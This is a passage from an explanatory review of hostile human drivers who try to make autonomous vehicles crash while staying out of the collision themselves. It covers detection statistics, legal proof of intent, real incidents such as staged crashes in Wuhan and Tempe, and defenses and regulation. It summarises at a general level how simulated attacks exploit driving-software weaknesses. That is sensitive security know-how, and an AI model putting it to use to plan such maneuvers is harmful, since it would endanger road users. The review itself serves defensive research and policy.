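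- Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer what a driver seems to be trying to achieve from how they drive. This comes closest to detecting intent, but an attacker and an impatient commuter may both seem to want the space in front of the AV.
- *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) looks for cars whose distance readings an attacker has altered. In its simulations, such a car repeatedly speeds up and slows down. An ordinary line of cars using ACC can do the same without an attack.

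### Why an accurate detector would usually be wrong

Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because hostile driving is presumably rare. If, for illustration, one cut-in in a million is hostile, then 100 million cut-ins include 100 hostile ones. A detector that catches 99% of hostile cut-ins and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 99 of those 100, but it would also raise about a million false alarms. Only about one alarm in 10,000 would be correct.

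Repeated alarms on the same car are much stronger evidence, at least in theory. Suppose one driver in a million is hostile and the alarms are independent, so that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that the driver is hostile by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. The probability is about 0.01% after one alarm, 1% after two and 49% after three.

Real alarms wouldn't be independent, because somebody who always drives aggressively would keep setting them off. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is aggressive and triggers an alarm on half of their cut-ins. If a million drivers each cut in three times, the detector would produce roughly these results:

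| Type of driver | Number of drivers | Chance of three alarms | Drivers with three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1 | 97% | 1 |
| Aggressive | 1,000 | 12.5% | 125 |
| Other | 998,999 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After three alarms, the probability that the driver is hostile is now less than 1%. After ten alarms in ten cut-ins, it would still be about 48%. If aggressive drivers triggered the alarm as reliably as hostile ones, no number of alarms would raise it above about 0.1%.

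A detector needs to look for behavior that differs between hostile and aggressive drivers. An aggressive driver usually wants to get ahead and leaves once there is room, while an attacker may have to stay near the targeted car until the maneuver works. An attacker might also approach only autonomous cars that run particular software, which a company could notice by pooling recordings from its fleet. These differences are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

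### What a court would need to prove

The law doesn't always require proof of intent. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is dangerous if it falls far below what is expected of a competent and careful driver and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Driving is careless if it merely falls below that standard. A court that looked only at the car's movements might find a low-liability maneuver neither dangerous nor careless.

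But the same Act requires the court to consider any circumstances that the accused knew about. Most drivers don't know that a particular lane change will send an AV into a barrier. An attacker who has rehearsed it in a simulator does know, and a competent driver with that knowledge wouldn't make the lane change. The same lane change could therefore be lawful for one driver and dangerous driving for another. This reading seems sound, but a court would need to test it.

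American law puts more weight on the driver's state of mind. California's Vehicle Code defines reckless driving as driving with "willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property". Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and purposely if causing the harm is their conscious aim. A prosecutor who could prove purpose could bring much more serious charges than a traffic offense, such as assault or murder.

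Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies Section 315b of the Criminal Code, on dangerous interference with road traffic, to drivers who misuse their cars to provoke collisions. The section mainly covers acts from outside the traffic, such as putting obstacles on the road. For drivers, the court has since 2003 required at least conditional intent to cause harm, meaning that the driver foresaw the harm as possible and accepted it.

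Criminal courts in Britain and the United States require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The 49% from three independent alarms would not meet even the civil standard.

### What vehicle recordings can show

Many cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few readings from just before a crash. Under US federal rules (49 CFR Part 563), these readings have covered the last five seconds and included the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the period to 20 seconds, with ten readings per second. The longer period would help an investigator because a maneuver may begin well before the crash.

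The attacker's car may save no data. Federal rules require a car's recorder to save data when an airbag deploys or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 s. Braking at 8 m/s² changes the speed by only about 4 km/h in that time, so an attacker who hits nothing would probably not trigger the recorder, even by braking as hard as possible.

The victim car's recorder is more likely to have data, but the readings it is required to keep describe only the victim car. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a log of events such as when the automated system was switched on and when it asked the driver to take over. Neither record shows what the attacker did, so an investigator needs the victim car's camera or lidar data, if the car saved it, or video from other vehicles.

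With good sensor data, an investigator could reconstruct both cars' paths, calculate the RSS distances and compare the attacker's driving with normal traffic. They could also replay the scene in a simulator without the attacker's car, as Song and colleagues did with one of their attacks, to see whether the victim's car would still have crashed. This could establish that the attacker caused the crash, but not that they intended it, because a careless driver can cause the same crash with the same movements.

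Proof of intent would more likely come from outside the cars. Investigators might find a copy of the victim car's software on the attacker's computer, simulator runs of the same maneuver, or messages about the plan. A driver who learned the maneuver from someone else and performed it by hand might leave none of this evidence.

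## Has this happened on real roads, and would the simulated attacks work there?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, must report its crashes to NHTSA, and very few of the serious ones resemble the simulated attacks. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured somebody or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

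| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Somebody crashed into a moving Waymo, for example at an intersection | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed near a Waymo without touching it | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Most of these crashes resulted from ordinary mistakes by other drivers. In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. In a successful Acero attack, the AV would instead run into a third party or a fixed object. Understanding AI identifies only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit a pedestrian or another vehicle and could plausibly share the blame. In that crash, the Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the review doesn't mention another driver provoking it.

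Waymo's own safety figures include only two single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury, compared with 46 in its benchmark for human drivers. A crash like the one at the bend would probably be in that category. None of this shows how often somebody tried and failed to cause such a crash. There is less information about other companies, whose US fleets are smaller.

One of the 78 crashes looks deliberate. According to Waymo's report, an SUV cut off a Waymo, which stopped. The SUV then backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again. A driver might back into another car by mistake once, but probably not twice. This was an open attack, though, and the SUV's driver didn't try to stay out of the crash.

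Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in bad places. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles passed it safely, but then an SUV trying to pass hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nobody provoked the stop, but the crash shows that an overcautious AV can endanger others without touching them, as Wan and colleagues feared. Unnecessary stopping therefore looks like a more realistic weakness in today's robotaxis than steering into a wall.

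### Drivers who admitted it

The clearest evidence of hostile intent comes from Arizona, where Waymo tested vans with human backup drivers. Police in Chandler recorded at least 21 attacks on the vans in about two years. Some people threw rocks, and one man pointed a revolver. According to The Truth About Cars' *Guns, Drunks, and Rage* (2018), the driver of a black Jeep played "chicken" with six vans by pulling into the oncoming lane, and at least one backup driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision.

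In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, a woman said that her husband "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of Waymo's vans. The couple said one had nearly hit their son. Police gave the husband a warning. Backup drivers told the police Waymo preferred not to prosecute, and some officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to hand over video. Waymo replied that it reported dangerous incidents and had given the police photos and videos. If the backup drivers were right, police records from those years probably leave out other incidents.

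A more serious case followed in nearby Tempe in January 2020. A former Waymo vehicle operator, hired through a staffing agency, drove erratically around two Waymo vans, then cut in front of one and braked hard, and the van hit his car. ABC15's *Man accused of intentionally causing Waymo vehicle to crash into his car* reports that he admitted "brake-checking" the van and that police arrested him on charges of aggravated assault, endangerment, criminal damage and reckless driving. The backup driver went to the hospital, and the van needed more than $3,500 in repairs, according to *Former Waymo Contractor Charged with Targeting Self-Driving Vans with Brake Checks* (Stumpf, 2020).

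The Tempe crash isn't evidence about driving software, however, because humans were driving both vans. Engadget's *Ex-Waymo driver arrested* (2020) reports that the backup drivers were in manual mode to try to avoid the erratic driver. One couldn't stop in time, and nobody knows whether the software would have done better.

In the 2020 Tesla video, Autopilot was steering when the car left the road, but there is no evidence that the passing driver wanted this.

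### Crashes staged for money

Fraudsters have long provoked human drivers into collisions that look like the victim's fault. World Journal's *滬男駕車1年碰瓷100次牟利19萬被拘* reports the arrest of a Shanghai man whom police suspect of staging more than 100 crashes in a year. He would slow down as if to let a turning or merging car go first, then speed up and hit it. He allegedly kept the damage below 2,000 yuan each time so that the other driver would be less likely to call the police. He was in more than 260 crashes that year and was found not at fault in most of them, and each crash looked innocent until investigators compared it with the others.

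A cruder version is common in the United States. WKBW's *New York State Police warn truck drivers about staged crashes on Thruway* describes a 2024 crash on the Belt Parkway in Queens, in which a car cut in front of a woman and stopped. She braked in time, so the other driver backed into her car. The two organizers of the scheme pleaded guilty and went to prison. The SUV that reversed into the Waymo did much the same, although its driver may just have been angry.

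Robotaxis could attract this kind of fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New defense against staged car crashes* (2024), fraudsters favor commercial vehicles, which typically carry at least $1 million of insurance, and Uber and Lyft drivers, who also tend to be heavily insured while working. A robotaxi is a commercial vehicle too, but its cameras and other sensors record what happens around it.

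At least one driver has tried this on real roads. *武漢的士司機故意「碰瓷」無人駕駛汽車被處罰 創當地先例*, a report by 陳 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes a taxi driver in Wuhan who hit two driverless cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service in the summer of 2025. Both times, the driverless car was changing lanes, and the taxi driver accelerated into it although he had room to avoid it. He collected 3,900 yuan in compensation, 1,900 of it for the first crash.

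Police noticed that the taxi had followed a driverless car before each crash and moved up close to the lane the car was about to enter. The driverless cars' logs showed that the software had detected the taxi and kept a safe distance while the taxi sped up. The police held the driver fully responsible, fined him 2,000 yuan, suspended his license for three months and helped the company recover its losses. Investigators inferred his intent from the repeated pattern, which they could hardly have done from a single lane change.

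Other staged crashes could be hidden among the minor collisions that Understanding AI's review left out, because a fraudster who wanted a quick settlement, as in Wuhan, would aim for a minor crash that attracted little attention. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. The newspaper doesn't suggest that any of these crashes were staged.

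### Deliberate blocking

Drivers can also use a car to trap an AV without hitting it. In Denver, a man has reportedly stopped his Toyota in front of Waymos, put traffic cones around them and thrown eggs at them. Waymo has linked him to about 30 attacks since it started service there in September 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that prosecutors first declined to file criminal charges because the eggs caused no damage, but later began collecting evidence of possible damage. Even when video clearly shows that a driver is hostile, it may be unclear which crime, if any, the driver has committed.

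Deliberate blocking can also be lawful. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol slowed traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco so officers could clear debris from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed back with the other traffic. In Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, one patrol car swerves into the gap the Waymo was heading for. A detector that used only the cars' movements might flag the officer as an attacker.

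### Has anyone confirmed a covert attack?

| Case | Was the driver's intent established? | What controlled the victim car? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep in Chandler, 2017–2018 | Partly admitted | Software, with a human backup | Vans stopped or a human took over |
| Brake-checking in Tempe, 2020 | Admitted | Human | The van hit the attacker car |
| Taxi in Wuhan, 2025 | Police inferred it from logs and driving patterns | Software | The attacker car hit the victim cars |
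| SUV and Waymo, 2025–2026 | Apparent from its actions | Software | The attacker car hit the victim car |
| Toyota in Denver, 2026 | Apparent from repeated attacks | Software | The victim cars were trapped |
| Passing car and Tesla, 2020 | No | Autopilot, with a human driver | The Tesla left the road |

The Wuhan case confirms that a driver has covertly staged crashes with AVs. But no publicly confirmed case appears to involve the kind of attack Acero searches for, in which the attacker car touches nothing and the victim car hits somebody else.

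The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence by itself, because a successful attack would look like an accident. The Waymo crash reports are better evidence because they include crashes whatever the cause, and hardly any of the serious ones have the outcome that Acero's attacker wants. However, this evidence applies only to Waymo. Openpilot and other Level 2 systems have a human driver, who may prevent the crash or be blamed for it.

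### Would emergency braking have prevented the simulated crashes?

Song and colleagues tested both systems without automatic emergency braking (AEB) because they found no simulator that supported it. They accept that AEB might have prevented some of the 250 collisions, but they give three reasons why it wouldn't prevent them all:

- The test protocol they cite covered only forward collisions, so a car could pass without being able to avoid a collision from the side.
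- AEB often failed to detect pedestrians and cyclists, especially at night.
- Sudden braking could cause the vehicle behind to hit the victim car.

The first two reasons rely on old evidence, including a Euro NCAP protocol from 2017 and a 2019 warning from the American motoring organization AAA. Euro NCAP has since added tests with crossing and turning traffic. In the United States, NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 that requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians both day and night. The rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Its tests don't include cyclists or vehicles that cut in, so part of the first reason still holds.

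Whether AEB prevents a crash depends largely on how early it detects the obstacle. If the obstacle is stationary, a car that starts braking t seconds before impact can stop in time only if its speed is below this limit:

highest avoidable speed = 2 × braking × t

With one second of warning and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop in time from at most 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, that speed falls to about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. The blocked-vision attacks gave the software at most one second, which may be enough on a city street but not on a highway. On a highway, AEB would still make the crash less severe. A car that slows from 25 to 15 m/s before impact loses 64% of its kinetic energy.

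AEB would probably help most when the driving software had detected the obstacle but misjudged it. In the police-car crash, a simple AEB system using measured distance and closing speed would not have relied on Autoware's wrong prediction, and it might have made up for the setting that stopped Autoware's planner from slowing down. AEB would help less if the attacker car hid the obstacle from every sensor. It wouldn't have prevented the 91 cases in which openpilot left its lane without a collision, because there was nothing to brake for.

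Of the 250 collisions, 118 came from openpilot's car-following tests on the highway. AEB exists mainly to prevent crashes into the vehicle ahead, but it has the least time to do so at highway speeds. Song and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with AEB, so the share it would have prevented is unknown.

### How a robotaxi differs from the tested systems

Openpilot 0.8.6 drove with cameras alone in these tests. Waymo's sixth-generation system, introduced in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Song and colleagues suggest that extra sensors would make blocked vision less likely, because it would be harder for an attacker to block a car's front and side cameras at the same time. A roof sensor can also see over a sedan, though not over a truck.

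Adding more types of sensor doesn't guarantee safety, since Autoware had all three in the tests and still failed. Better sensors would have made little difference in the police-car crash, because the mistake came after detection.

Backup systems may matter more. Waymo says its cars have secondary braking and steering, and a separate system that can stop the car if the main software fails to respond to an obstacle. Suppose the main software and the backup each miss one dangerous obstacle in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one dangerous obstacle in 10,000. But if a truck hides the obstacle from both, they will fail together, and an attacker would look for such a situation. A backup protects the car best when it uses different sensors and a different method from the main software.

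Another obstacle for the attacker is that Waymo, unlike the developers of openpilot and Autoware, doesn't publish its driving software. An attacker could rehearse on a similar system, but Acero's attacks didn't transfer between the two systems it was used on. Practicing on real Waymos would mean approaching them repeatedly in front of their cameras, and the attacker might be noticed, as the Wuhan driver was after only two crashes.

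Privately owned cars with closed software fall in between. An attacker could buy a Tesla and study how it responds on private land, but couldn't run thousands of trials the way Acero does, because the tests would be slow, expensive and possibly dangerous.

An attacker may not need access to the car's software to exploit a simple, predictable behavior. The Wuhan driver only had to recognize when a driverless car was about to change lanes. Keeping the software secret therefore protects better against the finely tuned maneuvers that Acero finds than against crude ones.

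### What happens outside the simulator?

Song and colleagues ran no tests with real cars, for safety reasons. They argue that their results should carry over because CARLA models traffic, weather and vehicle physics realistically, and because they used maps based on real places. They also replayed the attacks in different weather and with small command errors, but most replays failed, and all took place in the same simulator.

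Replays in CARLA can't reveal errors that come from CARLA itself. Its computer-generated images differ from real camera footage, so a neural network trained on real roads may make mistakes in the simulator that it wouldn't make on the road, or handle a simulated scene but fail in the real one. The glare attack is especially uncertain because it depends on how CARLA draws sunlight on a wet road. The failure caused by Autoware's deceleration setting is more likely to happen on real roads, because the planner would skip the same check on a real car with the same setting.

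The available physical evidence covers only parts of an attack. Wang and colleagues ran their tracker trials with real cameras but without a self-driving car. Gunter and colleagues tested real cars on the road, with no attacker involved.

A track test could connect these parts without endangering a third party. Safety testers already use soft dummy cars and pedestrians that a vehicle can hit without serious damage. Researchers could put one where the third party would be, drive the attacker car along a path from the simulator, and compare the result with runs where it drives normally or is absent. They would also need to run each version with AEB on and off, since an attack that succeeds only with AEB off would pose little threat to a car that has it.

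## What can developers and regulators do about it?

Song and colleagues propose extra sensors for blocked vision, retraining for perception errors and more conservative settings for planning errors. They tested only one of these, the changed setting that prevented an Autoware crash. Other researchers tested further remedies in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation or on recorded traffic. None of that work appears to have included an attacker who must avoid being in the crash.

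### Seeing past the car in front

A car can learn about an obstacle it can't see if another vehicle transmits what its own sensors have detected. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CooperDrive*, tested this with real cars at intersections with blocked views. Each car sends the others a short list of the objects it has found, with their positions, sizes and speeds. The receiving car adds them to its own list and limits its speed so that it can stop before the nearest predicted conflict:

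highest speed = √(2 × braking × distance to the conflict)

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop before a conflict 50 m ahead if it is traveling at up to 20 m/s, but only up to 10 m/s if the conflict is 12.5 m ahead. A car that receives an early report of the conflict can therefore slow down gently. In the tests, the cars reacted sooner and had more room left when they stopped. The average delay was 89 ms, in which a car at 25 m/s travels about 2 m. An attacker could send false reports, so the planner gives less weight to a detection if it arrives late or comes from a less trusted sender.

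This only works if a suitably equipped car has a better view. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used recorded city traffic to estimate how many equipped cars that would take. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied trackers.) They scored the danger at each moment when one road user couldn't see another, then added up the scores for as long as the blockage lasted:

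danger at one moment = k × relative speed ÷ distance²

Here k depends on how the two are moving, and the score can't exceed 1. The total fell substantially only when 75% to 90% of vehicles were connected, probably partly because both vehicles need a radio. If half of all vehicles have one, only a quarter of pairs can communicate. When unconnected vehicles could also receive warnings, connecting 25% of vehicles worked better than connecting 75% had without those warnings. These are reductions in a risk score, and nobody has shown that crashes would fall by as much.

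### Remembering what the camera has lost

Developers can also give a car a longer memory, which doesn't require help from other cars. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *BeyondSight* that about 30% of the road users in a standard set of driving recordings are completely out of view at any moment. Many end-to-end planners soon forget them. BeyondSight estimates where each remembered road user has probably gone, checks the new camera images, and keeps whichever estimate is more confident.

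In 600 situations where a hidden road user came near the car's planned path, BeyondSight lowered the average collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08. The rates appear to be percentages, as they are elsewhere in the paper, so collisions fell from about one in 600 plans to one in 1,250. These are too few collisions to establish that it halves the risk. The test also compared plans with recordings instead of letting the car drive.

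BeyondSight remembers only road users it has already detected, so it wouldn't help if the attacker car had hidden an obstacle from the start. It also wouldn't directly solve the problem at the bend, where the victim car could no longer detect the road itself. Papais and colleagues warn that a memory can become outdated if a hidden vehicle stops or turns suddenly.

Keeping more history can make a planner worse if some of it no longer applies. *Not All History Helps* (2026) presents a planner that selects which memories to use. In scenes where the car's speed changed, the planner's collision rate was 1.49%, compared with 3.08% for an earlier planner. *MomADv2* (2026), which also filters old information, raised the share of simulated drives completed successfully from 18.11% to 24.24%, though more than three quarters still failed.

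Planners can also allow for road users they have not yet seen. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, calculate everywhere a hidden road user could be if it obeyed the traffic rules. Their planner lets the car carry on if nobody appears but keeps enough room to stop if somebody does. As the car sees more empty road, it can rule out some of the possible positions, so it doesn't have to crawl past every parked truck.

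Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions from 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo. Their planner guarantees that the car avoids hidden road users who follow the rules, provided that it correctly detects everything in view. They demonstrate the planner in one simulated scenario, where it controls only the car's speed. To cover a stopped car hidden in front of the attacker's car, the developer would have to always assume that one might be there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this too cautious for normal traffic.

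### Making forecasts harder to mislead

An attack on trajectory prediction depends on small, precise movements, so adding random noise may spoil it. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, made 20 slightly different copies of the attacker's recent path and averaged the resulting forecasts:

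smoothed forecast = (1/20) × Σ forecast(path + random noise)

They tested two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on left turns from a driving simulator and on recordings from German roundabouts. The table gives the average forecast error in meters under the largest attacks, with whichever version of smoothing worked best against them.

| Predictor and traffic | Attack, no smoothing | Attack, smoothed | No attack, no smoothing | No attack, smoothed |
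|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 2.06 | 2.02 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 2.95 | 1.43 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 6.34 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Smoothing helped Trajectron++ a lot at roundabouts but made its ordinary forecasts about four times less accurate. On left turns, smoothing barely helped. These figures also somewhat overstate the benefit, because a developer would have to choose one version of smoothing before knowing the attack. Schumann and colleagues measured forecast errors, not crashes, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing could look for movements that work despite it.

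No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a fix for trackers that mix up two vehicles. Song and colleagues suggest retraining them. Comparing objects by appearance as well as position may also help. The tracker StrongSORT does this, and most of the real-world attempts to confuse it failed.

Beyond the work on following distance, there also seem to be no new measurements of how well safer default settings protect against hostile driving. Adding safety features doesn't always help, either. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied attacks on what the system perceives. They found that timely action by the driver or an automatic safety feature was important for preventing accidents, but that developers need to resolve conflicts between interventions.

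### Training on the attacks

The largest measured benefit comes from retraining planners on dangerous encounters, which roughly halved the simulated crash rates of the two planners Seyam and colleagues tested. Retraining worked better with scenes aimed at each planner's own weaknesses than with 50 scripted scenes. After training on the scripted scenes, SparseDrive crashed in 17.9% of tests and DiffusionDrive in 34.3%, which is 5.7 and 15.1 percentage points more than with the targeted scenes. Finding and rendering the targeted scenes took about 100 hours on a graphics processor per planner, which any carmaker could afford.

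In a test on recorded traffic, the stand-ins used to find the training scenes missed 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's. An attacker with a different search method might therefore find weaknesses that the training did not address. Encounters with oncoming vehicles were also still the hardest after training.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports smaller gains from a method that chooses scenarios the car can learn from. Removing attacks that no driver could have survived lowered the crash rate in adversarial tests from 35.77% to 33.27%. The complete method, which also adjusts its choices as the car improves, cut the crash rate by 26% relative to ordinary adversarial training.

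A car can also learn to handle attacks from one program but few others. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that a driving program tends to do best against the attack program used to train it. This makes some promising results harder to interpret. In *Adv-BMT* (2025), for example, cars trained on the tool's collision scenarios had the lowest collision rate of those compared, but the same tool had created the collision tests. Developers should therefore test a retrained car with an attack program that wasn't used to train it.

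### What caution costs

A car that leaves enough room may not need to recognize an attack. In *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020) tested simulated cars against challengers that changed their plans as the tested car responded. The researchers represented traffic rules as limits on the challengers' speed, acceleration and where they could drive.

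At a distance, a challenger tries to meet the tested car, assuming that it will keep doing what it is doing. Once close enough, the challenger treats the encounter as a game in which it tries to reach the tested car as soon as possible and the tested car tries to delay this as long as possible. If the challenger has a winning strategy, the tested car can't escape without braking, accelerating or steering harder than the challenger assumes it can.

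The tested car typically avoided a crash if it drove conservatively or made an extreme evasive maneuver. In one run, it escaped by accelerating at 2.6 m/s², when the challenger had assumed a maximum of 0.67 m/s². Capito and colleagues give only a few examples and no crash rate. In all three examples with several challengers working together, the tested car hit a challenger, so these weren't low-liability attacks.

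The caution that prevents a collision can also let a hostile driver hold up a robotaxi with very little effort. One challenger stayed in front of the conservative car and kept it from getting past. Sharp evasion avoids this problem, but the car may swerve into an occupied lane.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest making abuse less rewarding. For each possible path, their planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm to get every road user's risk. It then gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. In simplified form:

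counted risk = Σ (1 − responsibility) × risk

Responsibility is 0 for somebody who did nothing to create the danger, and it can approach 1 but never reach it. Suppose a reckless driver with a responsibility of 0.5 cuts in front of the AV. Hard braking would create a risk of 0.03 for the driver behind, while gentle braking would create a risk of 0.04 for the reckless driver. If everybody's risk counted equally, the AV would brake hard. Weighting by responsibility halves the reckless driver's risk to 0.02, so the AV brakes gently and avoids endangering the driver behind.

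The complete planner is also designed to spread risk evenly and limit the worst possible harm. That doesn't answer the ethical objection that a car has too little information to judge people. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen on how complicated moral responsibility can be. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing for their life, and the planner can't distinguish the two. A child in the back of the reckless driver's car would also lose some protection despite doing nothing wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that a planner has to work with limited information, and that imperfect ethical rules may still be better than none.

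The weighting would do little against a low-liability attacker anyway, because the planner assigns responsibility mainly for breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle or having had room to avoid the danger. An attacker who follows the rules would keep most of their protection. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weighting out of their 2,000 test scenarios because the simulated road users didn't react to the AV, so nobody knows whether it would deter anyone.

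### What a fleet can do that one car can't

A single car records only one odd lane change, but the company that runs the fleet can search every car's recordings for similar ones that ended in hard braking, replay them in a simulator and update all the cars.

Waymo did something similar after two collisions in December 2023. Two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software misjudged the path of the truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. Waymo updated its fleet over the following weeks and filed a recall. Nobody had attacked the cars, but an attack that exploited the same error would have required the same repair. No published study appears to measure how much sooner fleet monitoring would catch a hostile driver.

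A company can fix its software without identifying anyone. Trying to find the culprit is much riskier. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 unexplained emergency stops in a city with a million cars, and five other cars are near each stop. If those cars were random, the chance that at least one car in the city would be near three of the stops would be about 2%, so a car that was would look very suspicious.

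Taxis, delivery vans and commuters use the same roads every day. If 10,000 such vehicles accounted for half of the appearances, about 22 of them would be near three or more stops by chance. A company that reported all 22 drivers to the police would be accusing them of little more than using those roads regularly. These reports would add to the false alarms that any detector of unusual driving would raise.

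To make these comparisons, the company would have to store the license plates and movements of people who never agreed to ride in its cars. Police, employers or hackers might want that record for other purposes. A less intrusive system would compare only the maneuvers at first, delete ordinary footage quickly, and let a person look up a license plate only after finding a pattern that the vehicle's usual route couldn't explain.

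### Have companies responded?

Song and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of openpilot and Autoware. They say they also shared a report with 11 driving companies, three industry organizations and two policymakers. Their footnote names only nine companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Daimler Truck, so the count of 11 may include the two developers. The two organizations they call policymakers are NHTSA and SAE-ITC, an industry body affiliated with SAE International.

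Song and colleagues don't mention any replies, and none of the recipients appears to have published one. Both driving systems have changed greatly since then, but nothing links those changes to the report.

Celik and colleagues know of no developer that tests for malicious physical interactions, but Waymo has published a method for testing how its cars handle conflicts that other road users start. Waymo takes these conflicts from human crashes, its own test drives and expert knowledge, and compares the car with a model of an attentive human driver. Some hostile maneuvers would probably resemble these tests, but the published method is about traffic safety and doesn't describe an opponent who searches for the car's weaknesses while avoiding blame.

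Two of Seyam's colleagues work at Mercedes-Benz, so at least one carmaker has taken part in research on vehicles that deliberately threaten an AV. This doesn't show whether Mercedes-Benz tests its cars against such vehicles before releasing them.

### Do the rules cover an attacker who only drives?

The main vehicle cybersecurity rules focus on electronics. UN Regulation No. 155, which is mandatory for new cars in the European Union, defines cybersecurity as protecting electrical or electronic components from cyber threats. Its list of threats includes hacked servers, false messages and sensor tampering, but not hostile driving. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could ask about hostile driving, but the text doesn't clearly require manufacturers to test for it.

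ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that many manufacturers use to meet such rules, has a similar limit. It deals with threats to a vehicle's electronic systems, usually those that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker who only drives doesn't alter any data, and the victim car's camera correctly records a real car in its real position.

ISO 21448 fits the failures better. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance isn't good enough for the situation, such as Autoware's confusion of a police car with a passing vehicle. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and it doesn't settle how to treat a hostile driver in another car. The maneuver may therefore go unaddressed because the safety team regards it as an attack and the security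 team sees no intrusion.

A safety team that accepts the problem may still underestimate how often it will occur. Suppose a dangerous situation arises by chance once in 100 million km. A fleet that drives 1 million km a day would meet it about four times a year. An attacker who succeeded in a quarter of attempts, roughly the rate in Acero's replays with small command errors, could cause it four times in about 15 tries.

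National and EU rules mostly concern how safely the car drives, whatever the other driver intended:

- **United States:** No federal safety standard appears to require tests against hostile driving. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, and the law doesn't require the risk to be accidental. Its voluntary cybersecurity guidance mentions altered road signs, blinded cameras and attempts to trigger machine-learning errors, which comes close to adversarial driving without naming it.
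- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that crashed where such a driver would have coped could fall short even if somebody had provoked it. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.
- **European Union:** Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that their systems don't pose unreasonable risks to passengers or other road users. It relies on UN Regulation No. 155 for cybersecurity, so it inherits the uncertainty about attackers who only drive.

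Regulators could address much of the problem without writing a new standard. They could ask manufacturers to consider hostile drivers who obey traffic rules in the safety evidence they already submit, report the results of their searches for such maneuvers, and repeat the searches after major software updates.
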